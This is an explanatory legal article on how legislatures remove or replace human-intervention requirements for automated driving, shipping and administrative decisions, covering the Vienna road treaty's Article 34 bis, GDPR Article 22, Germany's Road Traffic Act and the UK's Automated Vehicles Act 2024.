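# Removing human-intervention requirements from law: road traffic, shipping and administrative decisions

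## What a human-intervention requirement is and how a law can drop it

A human-intervention requirement is a legal rule under which a person must perform an act, supervise it or be present while it happens. Road traffic codes require every vehicle to have a driver. Shipping law requires every ship to have a master, the person in command, who is legally responsible for it. Administrative statutes require an official to decide who gets a permit, a benefit or a tax refund. Most of these rules were written before any machine could do the work, so their drafters used phrases such as "the driver shall" or "the official shall". Once software can steer the car or check the application, the same words can make its work unlawful or leave its legal status in doubt. Legislatures in Europe, Australia and Japan have therefore begun to rewrite these rules.

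### Why the person is there

The person in such a rule usually does several jobs at once, which makes removal harder than striking out a word.

Discussion of the human's job focuses mostly on judgment. Many statutes give an authority discretion, the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes, because the legislature could not foresee every case. An official with discretion has to stay open to cases that the usual policy does not fit, and software that applies one fixed rule to every file cannot do that. A model trained on past decisions is more flexible, but the objection to it is that it predicts what officials would have done, while an authority is supposed to apply the law.

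Requiring a person also means that someone can be held responsible. Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes civil servants answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone whose rights an official has violated can demand prosecution and damages. When Finnish agencies began to issue decisions by computer, officials no longer made the individual decisions, and mostly only the public body's own liability to pay compensation remained.

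Then there is the hearing. An applicant can explain to an official something that no field on the form has room for.

The last job is catching mistakes, which nobody did in one Finnish case. In 2015 the computer system of the Social Insurance Institution worked out a student's total study time without allowing for his absence on military service. The tax authority's system took over the result and refused him a deduction. Nobody had told the student that a computer had made the decision. He noticed the problem years later, and an official issued a corrected decision by hand in May 2019. Officials make similar mistakes, but usually in one file at a time, while a fault in the code affects every file with the same features. The student's phone calls left him with the impression that many other decisions needed correcting.

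A legislature that removes a human-intervention requirement has to decide who or what will take over each task the person performed. For instance, having an official reconsider a decision later restores the chance to be heard but does not prevent errors in the original decision.

### Kinds of requirement

Some requirements are express, meaning that the text names the person or the human act. Under Article 8 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver," and Article 1 defines a driver as a person who drives. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) obliges the flag State, the country whose flag a ship flies, to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers. Finland's Local Government Act allows a municipal council to delegate its powers to other municipal bodies,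 elected officials and civil servants, a list that does not include computers.

Other requirements are implied by words that only make sense for a human being. They are harder to find because a search of the statute book for "person" or "official" misses them. Under Article 8 of the Vienna treaty, a driver must also be "in a fit physical and mental condition to drive". Even a court willing to call software a driver would have difficulty applying that condition to it. In shipping, Rule 5 of the collision regulations of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, obliges every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The agency summarises the rule in IMO's *COLREG*. One can read cameras and microphones either as a kind of sight and hearing or as further "available means" that supplement a sailor's eyes and ears.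 In administrative statutes, the usual signal is a phrase such as "if the minister is satisfied that". In immigration cases, Australian federal judges have interpreted discretionary powers as requiring the decision-maker to actively think the case through.

Requirements also differ in what the person has to do. Under a requirement to act, somebody must steer, navigate or read the application. Under a requirement to supervise, a machine may do the work while somebody watches and steps in when needed, as when a motorist uses lane-keeping assistance, an officer monitors the autopilot, or a tax official checks a sample of the computer's assessments. Under a requirement to be present, somebody must be in a particular place, such as a licensed person in the driving seat, the officer of the watch on the bridge, or an inspector at the premises.

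One kind of requirement is often mistaken for another. Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires a vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". This looks like a rule that somebody must sit in the car, but the article doesn't say where the driver must be. That leaves room to argue that a remote operator, a person who monitors or controls the vehicle from elsewhere, satisfies the article.

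For road vehicles there is also an engineering scale of how far the machine has taken over. SAE International, a standards body, numbers driving automation from 0 to 5, and the legal difficulty begins at level 3. From there up an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. (The treaty definition, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), is close to this: hardware and software that exercise dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis.)

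- At level 3 the system drives under limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
- At level 4 the system also handles its own failures, for example by bringing the car to a safe stop, so nobody has to be ready. It still works only within set limits, such as one district or one route.
- Level 5 is level 4 without the limits: any road and any conditions that a human driver could manage.

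These levels describe what engineers designed the vehicle to do. They have no legal force of their own, so operating a level 4 vehicle with an empty driving seat still breaks a national rule that requires someone to sit there.

### Four ways to redraft one clause

Suppose a licensing statute contains this sentence: "A licence shall be issued by an official who has examined the application." Drafters can use four techniques to let a computer do the official's work.

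| Technique | The invented clause after redrafting |
|---|---|
| Deleting the requirement | "The authority shall issue a licence to every applicant who meets the conditions in section 4." |
| Deeming it met | The old sentence stays, and a new one follows: "This requirement counts as met where an approved system has checked the application against section 4." |
| Permitting automation under conditions | The old sentence stays, and a new one follows: "The authority may decide by automated means if section 4 leaves it no discretion, the notice discloses the automation, and an official reconsiders the decision on request." |
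| Moving the duty to a new role | "The authority shall issue licences under the control of a licensing supervisor, who shall monitor the system, correct its errors and suspend it where necessary." |

Suppose a woman applies for a taxi licence, but a clerk has entered somebody else's conviction under her name in the criminal records register. The authority's system reads the register and refuses her application.

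Under the original sentence, she can argue that she meets the conditions and that no official examined her application. The procedural argument is useful because she can win on it without knowing anything about the register. If an official examined the file carelessly, that official may face disciplinary action and, in some countries, a claim for damages or a prosecution.

Deletion takes the procedural argument away. She has to show that the outcome was wrong, which means finding out why, and nothing in the new clause obliges the authority to tell her that a computer decided. The authority answers as a body and no individual does. There is collateral damage as well. Procedural law is full of duties addressed to "the official", such as rules on conflicts of interest and on advising applicants, and after deletion they have nobody to bind. (Something similar happens when an authority automates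 by internal order and leaves the statute alone, as Finnish agencies mostly did at first. The requirement then lapses in practice without any vote in parliament.)

A deeming clause leaves a requirement in place and treats it as met when a stated condition holds. The applicant can still challenge the procedure by asking whether someone approved this version of the system and whether it really checked her application against section 4. If either step was missed, the refusal is as defective as one that an official signed without reading. Otherwise, she has to prove that the register is wrong. The clause treats an examination as having taken place but doesn't make anyone the examiner, so a drafter who wants someone to be liable for a bad examination must add a separate provision. The technique leaves everything attached to the old requirement unchanged, which matters when many parties negotiated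 the text. The best-known example is Article 34 bis of the Vienna treaty. As the UK government (2021) explained to Parliament, the article treats the driver requirement as satisfied if the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical and operating rules.

With a permission clause, the applicant in this example does best. She is told in the notice that a computer decided, and she can ask for administrative review, in which the authority reconsiders the decision before the matter goes to court. An official who compares the two dates of birth will probably resolve the problem in minutes. However, the human check now comes after the decision and only for people who ask, so applicants who do not understand the refusal, or who give up, never get one. The authority is liable for the automated decision, and the reviewing official only for the review. Her protection also depends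 on the conditions in the clause. A permission clause with no conditions, only a sentence that the authority "may use a computer program", gives her almost no protection.

Moving the duty to a supervisor puts a named person back into the statute, but that person never sees the applicant's file. An applicant could complain that the supervisor ignored signs of mismatched names, but that is hard to prove from a single case. The supervisor is answerable for running the system badly, which is a different fault from misjudging an application. The remote operator has the corresponding role on roads and at sea. The new post must carry real power to intervene, because otherwise a supervisor with thousands of decisions a day and no practical means of stopping the system is blamed for results they cannot control.

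Statutes tend to combine these techniques, and the kind of requirement limits which ones a legislature can use. An express requirement is easy to delete, but an implied one may have no words to delete. If a provision uses the words "is satisfied that", for example, a court can keep interpreting them as requiring a human mind until the legislature adds a deeming or permission clause.

### What a national legislature cannot change alone

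A parliament is free to drop a human-intervention requirement from its statutes only if no higher rule contains the same requirement. In road traffic, the *Convention on Road Traffic* does. Article 3 requires member countries to make their rules of the road conform in substance to Chapter II, which includes the driver requirement in Article 8. They may add rules of their own if these are compatible. A country that simply deleted the driver from its traffic code would therefore be in breach of its obligations to the other parties, however its own courts interpreted the new code. Article 3 also obliges countries to admit foreign vehicles whose drivers meet the treaty's conditions, but this obligation does not cover a car with no driver. At sea, a flag State that lets a ship sail with nobody on board still has to explain in what sense a master is in charge of it.

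The treaty already used deeming before the negotiators took up automated driving. Under Article 3 of the 1968 text, a country's measures to admit vehicles that fall short of some technical conditions "shall be deemed to be in conformity with the object" of the treaty.

Constitutions rarely mention computers, so judges or parliamentary committees have to work out what limits they set. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council ruled on a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It upheld the law because of the conditions attached. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must explain its main characteristics on request. The person must be able to seek administrative review and go to court, where the judge can demand disclosure of how the algorithm works. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The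 Council also barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation, which excludes some uses of machine learning. In Finland the obstacle was the accountability rule in section 118 of the constitution. A government bill would have made an agency's director general personally liable for every automated decision, an example of moving the duty. The parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected in 2019 that such liability was artificial, because the director general had no real part in the decisions.

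In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a rule for decisions about individuals. Article 22, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It covers human beings and their personal data, so a shipping company's permit falls outside it. There are three exceptions:

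- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

For the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 guarantees the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article has no such list for decisions under a statute, the exception that public authorities mostly need. The legislature must choose "suitable" measures itself, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, states only that these may include human intervention. Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data under all three exceptions.

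For the taxi licence, this makes bare deletion the riskiest technique within the EU. The shortened clause does not authorise automated decisions or contain any safeguards, so an authority that used it would arguably have no exception to rely on. The permission clause in the table matches the statutory exception almost point by point. A deeming clause could also fit if the statute provides safeguards elsewhere.

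For years governments disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids such decisions outright or merely lets people object. European data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in their 2018 guidelines, while up to half of the member states did not. The EU's Court of Justice settled the point in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA: it is a prohibition in principle, and nobody has to invoke it first. (How much a human signature changes, when a machine has shaped the decision, is a separate dispute over the word "solely".)

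In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Several governments also disliked the new version. The Council presidency's compromise text, explained in April in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), returned to a prohibition with limited exemptions. It loosened one point in a recital, under which an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could also have taken it. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize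 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the Council and Parliament agree and a new text takes effect, national legislatures have to draft within the existing Article 22.

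## Road traffic treaties and Germany's Road Traffic Act

Germany passed its law on driverless vehicles in July 2021, a year before the road traffic treaty that binds it provided for them. During that year, the law may have conflicted with the treaty's requirement of a driver able to control the vehicle, depending on what "driver" means. Governments have never agreed on the word's meaning.

### Who counts as a driver

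The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* has 91 parties. An older treaty, signed in Geneva in 1949, remains in force and contains almost the same driver requirement. Both define a driver as a person who drives, which does not help much. *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law* (Vellinga, 2019) recounts the French delegate's objection during the Geneva negotiations that this "was not to define the word at all". The French version of the Geneva treaty therefore adds anyone who has effective control of the vehicle.

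National courts have had to define "driver" more precisely. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that a driver is someone who sets the vehicle in motion, keeps it moving, or is occupied with operating it or dealing with traffic. Dutch courts ask whether a person influences the vehicle's speed or direction through its controls, wherever that person is. A passenger who pulls the handbrake is therefore the driver at that moment, and so is a man who walks beside his car and steers it through the open window.

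Vellinga infers from such cases that a driver's actions must affect speed and direction immediately. A manufacturer or programmer determines speed and direction long before the trip. Companies and software also do not meet the treaties' licence and fitness conditions. In her view, a vehicle at SAE Level 4 or 5 has no driver, so the treaties needed revising.

Not every government accepts this. The American law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, found three readings in circulation in 2020:

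- Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, and some automated vehicles will have none.
- A human who controls the vehicle strategically, for example by choosing the destination or ordering it to stop, is a driver too, so every automated vehicle can have one.
- The treaties did not contemplate automated driving, so the driver requirement does not apply to it.

Smith thought the strict reading was more likely to appeal to civil-law countries that had copied the Vienna rules into their traffic codes. Common-law countries that had ratified only the Geneva treaty tended to prefer one of the other readings. The strict reading fits the text better, for the reasons Vellinga gives. Strategic control is also too broad a test, because a passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go has it but is not considered the driver. But Smith noticed that the choice was not purely a matter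 of interpretation, because once a solution looked procedurally achievable, governments took more interest in the reading that would permit it.

### The 2016 amendment and Article 34 bis

The parties first faced this problem with driver assistance. Article 8(5) of the Vienna treaty requires drivers to be "able to control" their vehicles, and it was unclear whether they still were when a car braked or kept its lane without their input. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 added Article 8(5bis), which treats systems that influence how a vehicle is driven as compatible with this requirement if they meet international technical rules on vehicle equipment, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment did not change the requirement to have a driver, and the override condition presupposes one.

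Article 34 bis goes further. Eight governments, among them France, Finland, Sweden and Russia but not Germany, put the text forward in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, whose road safety forum looks after both treaties.) The driver requirement "is deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system" that meets two conditions:

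- The system complies with technical regulations for vehicles and their equipment, meaning the domestic ones and any international instrument that applies.
- The system complies with "domestic legislation governing operation".

A final sentence confines the effect to the territory of the country whose regulations and legislation these are.

The clause covers only automated driving systems that exercise "dynamic control". The treaty text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal portal, defines this to include steering and controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. A lane-keeping aid that leaves the driver to watch the road doesn't qualify and stays under Article 8(5bis). The clause also applies only while the system is driving, so the ordinary requirement applies again when the system returns control to the driver.

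Under the territorial sentence, a German driverless shuttle that crosses into Austria is deemed to have a driver there only if Austria has its own legislation for such vehicles and the shuttle complies with it. The eight governments explained that no country should have to accept automated vehicles, or take action against them, just because a neighbour allows them.

Most parties then accepted the amendment by not responding. Under the Vienna procedure, a proposal counts as accepted unless at least a third of the parties reject it within twelve months, and it takes effect six months later. The UN circulated the text on 14 January 2021. Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands expressly accepted it, and Article 34 bis has been in force since 14 July 2022.

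Article 34 bis of the Vienna treaty deems only one requirement to be met, that the vehicle has a driver. By Vellinga's count, the word "driver" occurs more than 140 times in the treaty, mostly in rules about what the driver must do or avoid, such as distraction. Article 34 bis does not reassign any of those duties. It leaves them, and the question of who is responsible for a breach, to the "domestic legislation governing operation".

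### The Geneva treaty

The 1949 Geneva treaty has no such clause. Two-thirds of its parties would have to expressly accept an amendment, and because no proposal has reached that threshold, governments widely regard the treaty as unamendable. According to Smith, in 2020, 52 countries were party only to the Geneva treaty, 34 only to the Vienna treaty and 47 to both.

A poorly drafted amendment posed the greatest risk to the 47 countries, because exempting automated driving under the Vienna treaty could imply that it was unlawful under the nearly identical wording of the Geneva treaty. Some participants in the UNECE forum argued that a country that ratifies the Vienna treaty is no longer bound by the Geneva treaty, because the Vienna text replaces the Geneva text between its parties. Others replied that such a country still has Geneva obligations to countries that never joined the Vienna treaty.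 The second position seems stronger, since two countries cannot cancel what each of them owes to a third. The forum also considered a separate treaty on automated driving, and some governments hinted that they might leave the Vienna treaty and rejoin with a reservation.

The words "deemed to be satisfied" avoided the dispute over what "driver" means. Governments that read "driver" strictly can treat Article 34 bis as a change in the law, while those that read it loosely can treat it as a confirmation and continue to maintain that the Geneva treaty never prevented automated driving. Smith calls the ambiguity deliberate and defends it because it kept the consensus and moved the discussion on to what conditions would make automated vehicles reasonably safe. Countries bound only by the Geneva treaty, such as Japan, are worse off because they have a favourable interpretation and a non-binding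 UNECE resolution of 2018, but no clause to cite.

Germany is not a party to the Geneva treaty, so its legislature had only the Vienna text to reckon with.

### 2017: a driver who may look away

The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2003) is the consolidated text of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which dates from 1909. German traffic rules traditionally imposed duties on "whoever drives a vehicle", so the requirement of an attentive human was mostly implied, and lawmakers could not remove it by deleting a single sentence.

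In 2017 the legislature inserted §§ 1a and 1b for "highly or fully automated" driving functions, which correspond to SAE Level 3. Section 1a allows the operation of such a function if the driver uses it as intended, so a system designed for motorways may not be used on country roads. The vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules, recognise when a person has to take the wheel, and signal this early enough. The driver must also be able to override the system or switch it off at any time. This condition comes from the 2016 treaty amendment, and the Act requires it even of systems that meet international technical rules.

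Section 1b relaxes the human-intervention requirement. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must remain alert enough to take over without delay if the system requests it. The same applies if the driver notices, or ought to notice because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. For example, a driver answering e-mail in a traffic jam must react to an alarm. The law leaves the courts to decide what else should be obvious to a driver who is allowed to look away.

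Under § 1a(4) of the Road Traffic Act, anyone who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle is still a driver, even while not steering. The driver's duties under traffic law therefore still apply to that person, as does the driver's liability. After an accident, the driver is presumed to be at fault under § 18 and has to prove otherwise. To make that possible, § 63a requires the vehicle to record its position, the periods of automated driving and any requests to take over.

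Few people have used this freedom. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists two approved Level 3 systems. The Mercedes-Benz system worked at up to 95 km/h behind another car in the right-hand motorway lane, and the BMW system at up to 60 km/h. Each cost about €6,000 extra. Early in 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping the systems because they were expensive and demand was low. An earlier study by the research network innocam.NRW gave other reasons for the slow start, including that the 2017 rules did not fully release the driver from liability while the system was driving.

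The terminology has since been simplified. The government's bill for the Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) replaced "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The Bundestag adopted the bill, with changes, on 26 March 2026, and the upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), consented on 8 May.

### 2021: technical supervision

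Sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, allow Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver, but only within a defined operating area. In its bill, the government justified national legislation by the lack of harmonised international rules.

The Act replaces the driver with a *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervision), which § 1d(3) defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. This is the technique of moving the duty to a new role, here within a permission clause with many conditions.

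The conditions in § 1e also supply the criterion for letting the driver go, which is a list of things the vehicle must be able to do:

- It performs the driving task within its operating area without a driver intervening and without the supervisor watching permanently.
- It follows the traffic rules that apply to drivers. It also has an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, where a danger to one life or another is unavoidable, does not weigh people by personal characteristics.
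- It puts itself into a "minimal-risk state", a standstill in the safest available place with the hazard lights on. It must do so when it reaches the limits of its abilities or its area, when a fault affects the driving function, when the radio link breaks, and when it could continue only by breaking traffic law.
- It rejects a manoeuvre that the supervisor has specified if the manoeuvre would endanger people.

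So the system can refuse the supervisor's instruction, and the supervisor does not steer. She approves or specifies a manoeuvre, and the vehicle carries it out. (A separate regulation of July 2025 covers remote driving, in which a person does steer from elsewhere.)

The supervisor has four duties under § 1f(2). She must assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle signals to her and clear it if the data allow a judgment and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. She must deactivate the driving function at once when the vehicle signals the need. She must evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any necessary safety measures. When the vehicle enters the minimal-risk state, she must immediately contact the passengers and arrange the measures needed to keep traffic safe.

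All four of the supervisor's duties arise from something the vehicle does. A Level 3 driver must react to obvious circumstances even if the system gives no warning, but the Act puts no comparable duty on the supervisor. If the system misjudges a situation without detecting its own error, nobody has a duty to notice. The legislature relied on the manufacturer and the approval procedure to make such errors rare.

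Germany changed its Road Traffic Act about a year before Article 34 bis took effect. Smith reported in 2020 that countries with a strict reading of "driver" had justified their national steps by pointing to the amendment they expected or to implied exemptions in the treaties. Under the looser reading, Germany could also have argued that the supervisor counts as a driver, since the supervisor can order the vehicle to stop and so has strategic control of it. The question mattered little in practice because the implementing regulation came into force on 1 July 2022, two weeks before Article 34 bis did.

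### Three approvals

That regulation, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out the steps for getting an autonomous vehicle onto the road, which involve the manufacturer, the vehicle's owner and up to three authorities.

1. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating permit. It submits an operating manual, safety and IT-security concepts and a catalogue of test scenarios, and lends the authority a vehicle so that it can check the security measures. The KBA grants the permit if the documents and the vehicle meet the requirements and operation neither impairs the safety and flow of traffic nor endangers life and limb.
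2. The owner (the *Halter*, the person or company that keeps and runs the vehicle) draws an operating area on a map and applies for its approval. The competent authority under state law decides in consultation with the municipality, or the federal motorway company does for roads under federal administration. The vehicle must be able to cope with the area, and the roads must meet its technical needs. Operation must not endanger people significantly beyond the ordinary risk of local traffic.
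3. The registration office registers the vehicle once it has both approvals and liability insurance, and notes on the certificate that the driving function may be used only in the approved area.

Read literally, the KBA's safety standard would require that a vehicle endanger nobody, which no vehicle can guarantee. The standard for the operating area compares the vehicle with the traffic already there. In 2024, Britain chose a different standard, that of a careful and competent human driver.

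After approval, someone must take the vehicle for a test drive every day before operation starts and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. The vehicle also needs a complete inspection every 90 days and a general roadworthiness test every six months. The people responsible for this work need a master craftsman's certificate in vehicle mechanics, or an engineering or technician's qualification with three years' experience, plus training by the manufacturer.

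The supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. She also needs the manufacturer's training, a driving licence for the class of vehicle, and no more than three penalty points on her record.

### A shuttle behind a parked van

Suppose a municipal bus company runs a driverless shuttle on an approved route. A delivery van is blocking the lane, and the shuttle can only pass it by crossing a solid white line.

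1. The shuttle may not cross the line on its own, so it stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre, say crossing the line at walking pace, together with the data she needs to judge it.
3. The supervisor contacts the passengers immediately and arranges any measures needed to secure the traffic.
4. Before she may end the standstill, § 14(3) of the regulation requires her to investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and to document the result. With a van in full view of the cameras this should be quick.
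5. She assesses the manoeuvre. If the images show that the oncoming lane is clear, she has to release it, and the shuttle drives round the van by itself.

If glare has blinded the camera, she can't judge the situation from the data and may not release the manoeuvre. She might then specify another one, such as reversing to the last stop, but the shuttle must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. If a defect had caused the stop, she would have to drive the shuttle manually until someone had repaired it. If the shuttle is standing just behind a bend, where it endangers other traffic, someone must remove it from the road without delay. The investigation follows, using the recorded data.

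In step 5, the manoeuvre can be released only if it does not endanger road safety. Nothing in § 1f settles whether crossing the line then becomes lawful or remains a traffic offence with no driver to fine.

If the shuttle pulls out and hits a cyclist, the bus company, as owner, is liable under § 7 whether or not anybody was at fault. Only force majeure would excuse it, and a software failure normally doesn't count, because it is one of the risks of running the vehicle. The cyclist can claim directly from the company's insurer. The legislature doubled the ceilings on this strict liability for damage caused by automated or autonomous vehicles. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the doubled ceiling for personal injury is €10 million. A claim for negligence under the Civil Code has no ceiling.

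If the supervisor released the manoeuvre without looking at the images, she is also liable, but under general tort law, so the cyclist has to prove her negligence. A bus driver who made the same mistake would be presumed at fault under § 18, so the supervisor is better protected than the driver. This makes little practical difference to the cyclist, because the owner's insurer pays in either case. It matters more to the supervisor, although the 2021 Act requires the owner to take out liability insurance for her too.

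If a self-driving car hits a cyclist its sensors missed, the manufacturer should ultimately bear the loss under product liability law. The owner's insurer pays first and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, but this often fails because software faults are hard to prove and the insurer has limited access to the data. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software as a product and eases the burden of proof for injured people in technically complex cases.

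The cyclist has better evidence than she would after an ordinary accident, because Section 1g requires the owner to store the vehicle's position and speed, the times at which manoeuvres were approved, and every command sent from outside. She can demand any of this data she needs for her claim.

### Approvals so far, and the complaint about supervision

On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions. About 15 projects with driverless buses and shuttles were under way in German cities, but no company had yet moved a Level 4 pilot into regular service. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz were aiming to start robotaxi services in 2026.

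The test permits fall under different rules, which require the holder to ensure permanent monitoring. For autonomous functions, this means a technical supervisor who is present on site. The main relaxation in the 2021 Act, which allows supervision from a distance and without constant monitoring, had therefore not been used in regular traffic by that date, so no court can have tested the supervisor's duties in that setting.

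Section 1c requires the transport ministry to evaluate the 2017 rules scientifically after the end of 2019, and § 1l provides for an evaluation of the later ones. Little evidence has been available for official evaluation, as innocam.NRW found that Level 3 systems had not reached the market by 2022. When the parliamentary research service reviewed the regulatory obstacles in May 2026, it relied on studies from innocam.NRW, the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering and the testing association TÜV, and on submissions from industry.

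Much of the industry's criticism is that Germany moved the human requirement instead of removing it. Companies told the Fraunhofer researchers that the qualifications required of supervisors and of the staff who do the daily checks were too high. The car parts supplier Continental wants simpler monitoring duties and considers series operation conceivable only if those duties are manageable. The digital industry association Bitkom argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the daily test drive is not strictly necessary because modern systems diagnose themselves. It also wants a workable reading of the rule that a stopped vehicle must leave the road at once, in line with what applies to conventional vehicles. The criticism has some merit, since an operator that replaces a licensed bus driver with a driverless bus needs an engineer or technician on call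 and a master mechanic or equivalent in the depot every morning.

The supervisor's duty is much lighter than the driver's. A driver must stay with one vehicle for the whole trip, whereas the supervisor acts only on a signal, and neither § 1f nor § 14 of the regulation limits how many vehicles she may look after. With the owner's consent, she can also pass work to assistants. They need no degree, only three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade, yearly training with a practical test, and a licence if they release manoeuvres. Someone also has to speak to passengers in a stranded shuttle. The association of German transport companies (VDV), whose members would have to employ these people, considers regular driverless service possible in principle under the existing law and wants only details changed.

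The reply about supervision seems right, as long as one person can look after many vehicles. That depends on how often the vehicles stop and need the supervisor to act, which can only be learned from regular service. The daily test drive is harder to defend, since it takes the same labour for every vehicle however rarely the supervisor has to act.

The main obstacle identified in the studies and by companies is the lack of internationally harmonised rules, which makes it hard to sell enough vehicles to cover development costs. The EU has had its own type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. Article 34 bis does not solve this problem, because each country's permission applies only within its own borders.

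## The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Germany put a qualified person on call in place of the driver, whereas the British Parliament gave most of the driver's legal responsibility to companies in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act largely follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend changes in the law. It covers Great Britain but not Northern Ireland, which has its own traffic law. Ministers have not yet brought most of the Act into force, including its central provisions. Once in force, it will be the domestic legislation that Article 34 bis of the Vienna treaty calls for.

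### When a vehicle drives itself

British traffic law used to imply, more than require, that a vehicle had a driver, since the offences in the Road Traffic Act 1988 mostly concern a person who drives. Section 53 of the 2024 Act makes the requirement explicit by adding a new offence, section 34B, to the 1988 Act. A person commits it by using a vehicle on a road, or letting someone else use it, while no individual is controlling it or in a position to do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills somebody. Section 34B also lets companies operate without a driver while an authorised feature that needs nobody in charge is switched on and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

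Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

The monitoring condition excludes the most vehicles. A car with lane-keeping assistance fails it, however good the software, because the motorist has to watch the road. A robotaxi also fails if a remote operator watches the camera feed, ready to stop the car immediately. If the operator only answers the car's requests for advice, the car still travels autonomously because she is not monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. In Malay Mail's *London poised for Waymo’s first European robotaxi service* (2026), a London taxi drivers' leader complained that robotaxis are less autonomous than companies claim because human agents stand ready to help remotely.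 Under the Act, whether these agents make a car less than autonomous depends on how quickly they are meant to step in, and section 1 sets no time limit for "immediate" intervention.

A car at SAE Level 3 can qualify as well, because its user need not watch the road.

### The careful and competent driver

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a single vehicle or a whole type if it satisfies the "self-driving test". The vehicle must have a feature designed to drive it autonomously, and that feature must be able to do so "safely and legally". A vehicle drives safely if it reaches "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A traffic infraction is anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if an individual were in control, regardless of that individual's state of mind. The test applies to particular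 places and conditions, so an authorisation might cover only motorways in daylight.

Whether a vehicle is acceptably safe depends on a statement of safety principles, which the minister must draft and both Houses of Parliament must approve before anyone can authorise a vehicle. Under section 2, the statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

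The Law Commissions had consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and something safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but otherwise disagreed, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. The previous government proposed the careful and competent driver, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

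In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, the lowest standard the Act allows. The department argues that this is still well above average, because the average includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard and that a draft UN regulation on automated driving systems uses the same benchmark. It expects a stricter British rule to delay the vehicles and their safety gains.

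Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, drive predictably, and respond safely to the emergency services. Driving examiners already judge people this way, and two government agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

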